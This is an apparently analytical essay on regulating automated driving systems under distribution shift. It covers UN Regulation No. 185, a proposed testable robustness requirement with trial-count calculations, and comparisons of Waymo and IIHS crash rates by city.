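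The text of Regulation No. 185 partly supports this criticism. In a September 2026 paper, the United Kingdom identified requirements with no provisions for assessing them, and assessment provisions with no matching requirement. Two authorities could therefore check the same safety case differently. This matters because, under the 1958 treaty, an approval in one country allows sales in the others without further checks.

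Regulation No. 157 shows how a fixed criterion works. If another car cuts in at a lower speed, the lane-keeping system must avoid a collision when

time to collision > v / (2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds

where v is the difference in speed in metres per second. The first term comes from braking at 6 metres per second squared. Removing a speed difference v takes a distance of v²/(2 × 6), and dividing this by v gives the time. The remaining 0.35 seconds allow for delay. With a difference of 10 metres per second, the limit is 1.18 seconds. The other car's sideways movement must also have been visible for at least 0.72 seconds.

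Anyone can check whether a system has passed a fixed test. But a track test with a standard car in good weather measures how fast the system brakes for something familiar, and would show little about how it handles an unusually shaped trailer or driving habits in another country. A fixed test addresses distribution shift only if its designers deliberately include conditions that the system has not trained on.

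The American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators (AAMVA), which represents state licensing authorities, takes a position between the two sides. In its comments on the draft GTR, AAMVA (2026) supports outcome-based rules but asks for independent review of safety cases, public summaries, and minimum standards for test protocols, simulation and real-world checks. It also suggests starting deployment in well-mapped areas and expanding as evidence accumulates. Minimum standards would give assessors results they can compare, and the safety case could cover what the tests leave out.

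AAMVA argues for mutual recognition, in which countries accept capabilities that a system has demonstrated in another country. This is harder to reconcile with the evidence on transfer. In the experiments by Feng and colleagues, a prediction model trained in Boston did much worse in Pittsburgh, within the same country. Authorities could sensibly accept one another's audits of a management system or a simulator, but they would need local evidence before accepting claims about driving. AAMVA asks for documents that show how a system handles differences in traffic law, which would cover part of the problem.

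FIA, the international federation of motoring organisations, describes the UN rules in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* as the beginning of an evolving framework rather than definitive validation of the technology. That description is fair for distribution shift because, with the possible exception of China's standard, none of the instruments below sets a numerical limit on the loss of performance under shift or requires a cross-dataset test.

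| Instrument | Status at the end of 2026 | Closest requirement or advice on unfamiliar conditions |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 185 | Due to become binding on January 30, 2027 in countries that apply it | Safety case for foreseeable scenarios in the ODD; monitoring after launch |
| GTR 26 | Template for national law | Same as Regulation No. 185 |
| UN guidance on both | Draft; possible adoption in March 2027 | Explains what evidence to provide |
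| UN reference document on AI | Draft | Names distribution shift, concept drift and insufficient test coverage as risks |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Binding | Safety in ordinary, critical and failure scenarios, including bad weather |
| EU AI Act, Articles 10 and 15 | Law, but applies to vehicles only through other rules | Appropriate robustness; data suited to the place of use |
| US federal rules | No ADS standard; voluntary guidance under revision | None before sale; recalls for defects |
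| UK Automated Vehicles Act | Law; full scheme planned for late 2027 | Safety at least equal to careful and competent drivers |
| China's GB 44721:2026 | Published; binding for new types from July 1, 2027 | Builds on the GTR draft, with more detailed provisions |
| ISO 21448 | Voluntary | Search for unknown hazardous scenarios |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Voluntary | Representative data; independent test sets |
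| ISO 34502 and 34503 | Voluntary | Systematic scenarios; common description of the ODD |
| UL 4600 | Voluntary | Argument about data coverage, with independent assessment |

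## What a testable robustness requirement would contain

A testable requirement defines a failure, limits how often it may happen, lists the conditions in which the limit applies, and specifies how much evidence the manufacturer must supply. For pedestrian detection, it might read: "Testing must show with 95 percent confidence that, in each listed condition, in a city from which the developer has used no data, the vehicle detects more than 99.9 percent of pedestrians in time to stop." Other failures, such as driving past a closure sign, would need their own clauses. Most parts of the requirement have published precedents, but their combination and the numerical limits below are a proposal, not an established standard.

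### Conditions and held-out sources

The requirement starts by dividing the operational design domain (ODD) into conditions that a tester can recognise. For example, five road types, three kinds of weather and four light levels make 60 conditions. Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues at the chipmaker Qualcomm describe a similar approach for datasets, based on ISO/PAS 8800, in *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025). In their approach, developers set data requirements by country, weather, light and road type, and build test sets that cover a range of conditions.

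The test data should come from cities, seasons and vehicles that are absent from the training data. Some public datasets already hold out whole areas or cities. Navarro and colleagues give a general method in which one function assigns each recording a property and another uses that property to place the recording in training or testing. They used properties of traffic and maps, but the method also works for city, season or vehicle.

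Holding out cities, seasons and vehicle models all at once uses up a lot of data. Recordings from eight cities, four seasons and three vehicle models make 96 combinations. If the tester holds out two cities, one season and one vehicle model, only 6 × 3 × 2 = 36 combinations remain for training. No developer would want to sell a system trained on so little of its data. Its test results would also be weak evidence about a version retrained on all the data, since retrained models with equal scores can behave differently.

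A better option is to test the finished release in a place or season in which the developer hasn't yet collected data, such as the next city on its launch list or a known city in its first winter of service. The developer can train on the new recordings after the test, but the next release then needs to be tested in a different place or season.

### Limits on the worst condition and on the loss

A robustness requirement needs to limit the miss rate in each condition as well as the average. Suppose the 60 conditions are equally common, and a detector misses 0.02 percent of pedestrians in 59 of them and 4 percent in the last. Its average miss rate is 0.086 percent, so it passes a limit of 0.1 percent on the average but fails the same limit applied to each condition. The limit on the average needs to be stricter than the limit for each condition, because otherwise a detector could come close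 to the maximum miss rate in every condition and still pass.

The limits should apply to confidence bounds rather than observed rates, because the worst of 60 results will look bad by chance. If the true miss rate is 0.1 percent in every condition and each test includes 3,000 pedestrians, the expected result is three misses per condition, but the chance that at least one condition shows eight or more is about 50 percent.

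The requirement should also limit how much worse the system performs than a reference trained on data from the target environment. Suppose a detector misses 0.08 percent of pedestrians in an easy new city, and the same design trained there misses 0.01 percent. The detector meets the absolute limit, but its miss rate is eight times what local training would have achieved, which suggests it could do badly in a harder city. The absolute limit is still necessary because the gap can be small when the reference is also poor.

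The closest precedent is the stability score that Navarro and colleagues use for prediction models, where 1 means no loss. They compare each model with a version trained and tested on a random split, so a low score can mean either poor transfer or a harder test. The score also averages several error measures, which can hide a loss on one of them. MTR scored 0.991 on scenarios from which the researchers had removed irrelevant road users, even though its final displacement error was 21 percent higher there than in validation. The score stayed high because the predicted paths hit other road users 39 percent less often, but many of the road users they could have hit had been removed. A requirement should limit the loss on each measure separately.

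### The monitor and later releases

A test of the runtime monitor should measure how often the vehicle responds in time to unfamiliar conditions and how often it responds without cause. The developer must not know the unfamiliar conditions in advance, because they could otherwise set the monitor's threshold to suit them. The requirement must also limit the number of false responses per hour of driving. Showing with 95 percent confidence that false emergency stops happen less than once in 10,000 hours requires about 30,000 hours of driving without one.

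Each software release needs a new test. Waymo says it evaluates every candidate release against acceptance criteria before deployment. For perception, a tester can save work by running the old and new releases on the same recordings and reviewing only the cases where their outputs differ. For planning, the tester has to run the scenarios again in closed loop. Expanding the ODD adds conditions to test. In the example above, adding snow as a fourth kind of weather raises the number of conditions from 60 to 80.

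| Part | Published precedent | Proposed addition |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions | ISO 34503; Abbaspour and colleagues | Minimum number of trials in each |
| Held-out sources | Datasets split by area or city; Navarro and colleagues | New test city for each release |
| Worst-condition limit | Research results listed by city or weather | Pass mark for every condition |
| Limit on loss | Target-trained references; stability score | Maximum loss on each measure |
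| Runtime monitor | Benchmarks on recorded images | Test of the vehicle's response |
| Retesting | Waymo's own evaluation of each release | Independent test on fresh data |

### How many trials are enough

Suppose a detector's true miss rate is p and it faces n independent trials. The probability that it misses nobody is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the highest miss rate that a perfect result leaves plausible at 95 percent confidence:

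p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from ln 0.05, which is −2.996. Bounding the miss rate at 1 in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 trials without a miss, and doing so for each of 60 conditions takes about 180,000.

Each of these bounds has up to a 5 percent chance of being wrong, so about three of the 60 could be wrong. If all 60 must hold with 95 percent confidence, the Bonferroni correction divides the 5 percent equally among them. Each condition then needs ln(60/0.05) / 0.001, or about 7,090 trials, for a total of about 425,000.

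Whether an authority needs the larger number depends on how it uses the results. If it approves each condition that passes and excludes the rest, it needs the correction, because otherwise it may approve several that are too dangerous. If the vehicle must pass all 60 to be approved, 3,000 trials per condition are enough. A system that exceeds the limit in even one condition has at most a 5 percent chance of passing that condition, and therefore of passing all 60.

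A zero-miss test also fails good systems. A detector with a true miss rate of 1 in 10,000, ten times better than required, has a 74 percent chance of passing in one condition but practically no chance of passing in all 60. A larger test that allows some misses can solve this. With about 10,500 trials and up to five misses per condition, the bound is still 1 in 1,000, and this detector passes all 60 conditions about 95 percent of the time. The total rises to about 630,000 trials.

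### Frames from the same drive

These figures assume that trials are independent, but neighbouring video frames are not. Even encounters with different pedestrians are not independent if they occur on the same drive, because they share the weather, the streets and any dirt on the lens.

If each drive supplies m trials and any two trials from the same drive have correlation ρ, then n trials are worth only about

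n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Suppose a tester records 3,000 pedestrians on 30 drives, 100 on each, and ρ is 0.05. The effective sample is 3,000 / 5.95, or about 504, so a perfect result gives a bound of 0.6 percent instead of 0.1 percent. To reach an effective sample of 3,000 at 100 pedestrians per drive, the tester would need 17,850 pedestrians from about 179 drives. Spreading the pedestrians over more drives reduces the number needed. At ten per drive, 4,350 pedestrians from 435 drives would be enough.

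A tester can't estimate ρ from a test with no misses, because there are no failures to compare. The tester has to estimate ρ from an earlier, less accurate release or, to be safe, count each drive as a single trial.

### Miles on public roads

The same bound applies to deaths. In 2013, US traffic killed about 1.09 people per 100 million miles. *Driving to safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) calculated that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles (3 divided by this rate) without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that its death rate was no higher. With one death, the distance rises to about 435 million miles.

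Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not provide enough evidence before launch, because the fleets of the time would have needed tens or even hundreds of years to drive the required distance. Waymo's fleet has now driven almost that far, though mostly in commercial service. Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, and says this is still too few for a meaningful comparison of deaths. The total also includes many software releases, so even a perfect record would be weaker evidence about the current release.

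*Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) explains that showing a lower rate of less serious crashes takes fewer miles because these crashes are more common. In Waymo's cities, the human benchmark for crashes with any injury is 3.77 per million miles, so less than a million miles without one would be enough to show a lower rate. For serious-injury crashes, the benchmark is 0.21 per million miles, so it would take about 14 million miles without one.

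### Crash rates city by city

In 2025, Waymo's researchers published a peer-reviewed comparison covering 56.7 million driverless miles. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) reports that the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. Waymo has since used the same methods for its own figures. The table shows crashes per million miles, regardless of fault, through June 2026.

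| Area | Driverless miles | Any injury, Waymo | Any injury, human benchmark | Serious injury or death, Waymo | Serious injury or death, human benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 million | 0.56 | 1.95 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| San Francisco | 82.4 million | 0.67 | 6.71 | 0.02 | 0.39 |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.86 | 2.49 | 0 | 0.15 |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 0.52 | 3.25 | 0 | 0.17 |
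| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0.81 | 6.44 | 0 | 0.22 |
| All | 271.3 million | 0.67 | 3.77 | 0.01 | 0.21 |

Overall, Waymo's rate of injury crashes is 82 percent below the benchmark. Waymo has recorded no serious injuries in Los Angeles or Atlanta. In Los Angeles, 3/n gives an upper bound on the serious-injury rate of 0.04 per million miles, well below the human rate. In Atlanta, the bound is 0.35, above the human rate of 0.22, so this record doesn't yet show that the cars cause fewer serious injuries there than people do. In its September release notes, Waymo (2025) had left Atlanta out of its comparisons because of limited mileage.

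An independent study found a smaller reduction. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), examined about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. Companies have to report many minor crashes that a human driver would never report, so the researchers read the descriptions and kept only the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. This left 64 Waymo crashes. The table again gives rates per million miles.

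| Area | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.10 | 4.63 | −76% |
| San Francisco | 1.56 | 2.40 | −35% |
| Los Angeles | 1.16 | 4.01 | −71% |
| Austin | 3.60 | 3.48 | +3% |
| All | 1.28 | 4.06 | −68% |

The Austin figure comes from two crashes. Its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.4 to 13 crashes per million miles, so the true rate could be far lower or far higher than the human rate. Other companies don't publish their driverless mileage, as IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) notes, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates.

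### Adjusting the human benchmark

The human benchmarks in the two studies differ most for San Francisco, probably because they cover different streets. Teoh and colleagues used the average for the whole urban area, without freeways. Waymo starts from county data, also without freeways, and gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most:

benchmark = Σ_a w_a × r_a

Here w_a is the share of Waymo's miles in area a, and r_a is the human crash rate there. Suppose human drivers have 8 crashes per million miles downtown and 2 in the suburbs, and do 20 percent of their driving downtown. Their city average is 3.2. If 70 percent of the robotaxi miles are downtown, the adjusted benchmark is 6.2. A fleet with 2 crashes per million miles is 68 percent below the adjusted benchmark, but only 38 percent below the city average.

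Waymo also adjusts the human injury rate upward because people don't report an estimated 32 percent of injury crashes to the police. Applying the same correction to the injury rates from Teoh and colleagues gives 1.96 for Phoenix and 2.54 for Los Angeles, almost the same as Waymo's benchmarks, but for San Francisco it gives 1.87, far below Waymo's 6.71. The choice of streets therefore seems to explain most of the difference in San Francisco. Waymo's choice is fairer if its cars spend most of their time in the more dangerous areas, but the reported reduction depends heavily on that choice. Against a benchmark of 1.87, Waymo's injury rate would be 64 percent lower instead of 90 percent.

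Neither benchmark adjusts for time of day, because the human mileage data are annual totals. Teoh and colleagues found that 41 percent of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27 percent of human drivers' crashes. Waymo's cars may do worse at night or may drive more at night, and we can't tell which without mileage by light level. Public crash data therefore can't show whether a fleet meets a limit for its worst condition.

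About half of the Waymo cars in these crashes were empty, which lowers the injury rate because fewer people were at risk. Empty cars can't explain the whole reduction, since Waymo's count includes injuries to people outside its cars.

### Why miles in one city are weak evidence for another

Waymo's injury rates range from 0.52 to 0.86 across five cities, while the human benchmarks vary more than threefold. This is the best public evidence that a driverless service can expand without losing its safety record. But Waymo prepares for each city before starting driverless service there, so the figures show only that its way of entering cities has worked so far. They don't show that its software would drive safely in a new city without that preparation.

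Five cities are also a small sample. If we count each city as one trial and treat the five as random draws from all the cities Waymo might enter, five successes out of five give a 95 percent upper bound of 45 percent on the share of cities where its cars would do worse than people. Fifteen out of fifteen would lower the bound to 18 percent, and lowering it to 5 percent would take 59 cities without a failure. These bounds are pessimistic because they ignore how far the rates are below the benchmarks. They could also be too optimistic, because Waymo chose these cities and none of them gets much snow.

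A fleet can drive many miles overall but very few in a particular condition. Suppose a fleet drives 90 million miles in a dry city without a serious-injury crash, and 1 percent of those miles are on wet nights. The upper bound on its serious-injury crash rate is 0.03 per million miles overall but 3.3 on wet nights, about 16 times the average human rate in Waymo's cities. If the fleet then moves to a rainy city, the wet-night bound is the relevant one.

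Insurers face this problem when they price coverage for a robotaxi service in a new city. Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, analysed 648 Waymo crashes, including minor ones, from June 2025 to April 2026. The crash rates per million miles were 2.9 in Phoenix, 7.0 in San Francisco, 7.2 in Los Angeles and 10.2 in Austin. An insurer using the pooled rate from the other three cities would have expected about 345 crashes in Phoenix, but only 134 happened.

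Jang had to estimate each city's mileage from Waymo's published totals, and the figure of 7.3 million for Austin looks too low. Austin's total rose from 10.7 million miles at the end of 2025, according to an earlier version of Waymo's page, to 21.1 million six months later. Austin's true crash rate is probably lower than 10.2, but a pooled rate can still be badly wrong for a single city.

One remedy is to give more weight to similar cities. Jang trained a small network to measure similarity from road layouts, population data and human crash records. It rated Boston as similar to San Francisco, and Denver as similar to Austin and Phoenix. With only four cities, the measure predicted crash rates no better than treating all cities as interchangeable. In simulations, it took about twelve cities to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the measure's advantage over a simpler one.

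The forecasts for new cities were very uncertain. The 95 percent interval was 0.14 to 8.3 crashes per million miles for Boston and 0.05 to 11.3 for Miami. The central estimates, 1.2 for Boston and 0.7 for Miami, were lower than the rate in any of the four existing cities, so the method may also be too optimistic.

Local driving quickly improves such a forecast. In Jang's example, a first million miles in Boston without a crash would halve the central estimate, and three crashes would nearly double it. To make experience from other cities more useful, operators could publish:

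- Miles and crashes by condition and software release, so that others can reweight them for the new city's weather and roads.
- Results for every city they serve, including those with too few miles for a separate comparison.
- A forecast for each new city before launch. If an operator predicts 0.8 injury crashes per million miles, it should expect four in the first 5 million. If the forecast is right, ten or more would happen less than 1 percent of the time, so the operator would have to explain such a result before expanding further.

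Even then, the evidence would apply only to that operator. Teoh and colleagues caution that their results may not hold for Waymo's future locations or for other companies' vehicles.

### Different sensors

A manufacturer could fairly object that public datasets don't match the sensors on its vehicles. A detector that relies on a particular lidar can lose most of its accuracy on another, so a poor score on nuScenes may be weak evidence about a car with different equipment.

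The requirement should therefore specify how to collect the test data instead of naming a dataset. An independent tester could drive the production vehicle through the test city and record what the vehicle's sensors receive. A second set of sensors, which the vehicle's software can't use, would help the tester establish where the pedestrians were. If the car passes 60 pedestrians an hour, 180,000 trials would take 3,000 hours, or 150 hours for each of 20 cars. Rare conditions and correlated trials would increase the driving time considerably.

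Public data are more useful for planners, which can work from the positions of other road users. Drone recordings of German streets, for example, can test a planner regardless of which cameras the vehicle has. Researchers can also use public datasets to compare designs, though not to certify a particular car.

### Secret and refreshed tests

Developers can also tune a system to any test they know well. Private test sets like Kaggle's are a partial solution. For vehicles, an authority could publish the rules for choosing streets and conditions but keep the recordings secret.

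Repeated attempts are still a problem. A system that should fail has up to a 5 percent chance of passing by luck, and ten independent attempts raise this to as much as 40 percent. If the developer learns only whether the system passed overall, every failed attempt gives the same result, so the developer's changes can't depend on the details of the test. A Bonferroni correction for ten attempts is then enough, and it raises the number of trials per condition from 3,000 to about 5,300.

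A separate result for each of 60 conditions would reveal far more about the test than a single overall result. But a developer needs to know what went wrong to correct it. The authority could disclose the failed conditions and then replace their recordings.

The authority should also replace the whole test set regularly and publish the old one, so that outsiders can check the labels. Replacement makes scores from different years harder to compare, as happened with the new ImageNet photographs. Running one older software release on both sets would show how much harder the new set is.

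### From missed pedestrians to crashes

Two components with the same error rate can cause different numbers of crashes. Suppose a detector misses pedestrians in 0.1 percent of frames, and each pedestrian is in view for 50 frames. It might miss one in 20 pedestrians for a single frame each, which is usually harmless, or one in 1,000 in all 50 frames.

The requirement should count pedestrians instead of frames, and count a pedestrian as missed only if the system detects them too late for the car to stop. At 50 km/h, with a reaction time of half a second and braking at 7 metres per second squared, a car needs about 21 metres to stop. A pedestrian first detected at 15 metres would count as missed, even if the system detected them in every later frame.

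The link to crashes then has three factors:

pedestrian crashes per mile = e × m × u

The expected number of pedestrian injury crashes per mile is e × m × u, where e is the number of pedestrians per mile for whom the car must brake, m is the share it detects too late, and u is the share of late detections that end in a crash with an injury. Suppose e is one per 50 miles and u is 5 percent, because most pedestrians step back or the car still slows enough. If m is 1 in 1,000, there would be one such crash per million miles. The human benchmark in Waymo's figures is about 0.34 per million, so the limit of 1 in 1,000 would be too weak. Just matching the benchmark would take a miss rate of about 1 in 2,900 and about 8,800 trials per condition.

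The values of e and u here are invented, but an operator can estimate them from its own recordings. It can then compare the predicted number of crashes with the actual number in cities it already serves. If the prediction is far off, the formula can't support a limit for a new city. The formula covers only detection, so a separate closed-loop test is needed to catch a planner that fails to respond to a detected pedestrian.

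Some dangerous behaviour hardly appears in crash data. For example, Streetsblog NYC (2026), an advocacy news site, reports that Waymo's cars have failed to stop for school buses in both Austin and Atlanta. Waymo's injury rates in both cities are more than 80 percent below the human benchmark. A requirement based on injury rates alone would have missed the problem, so stopping for school buses needs its own clause and trials.
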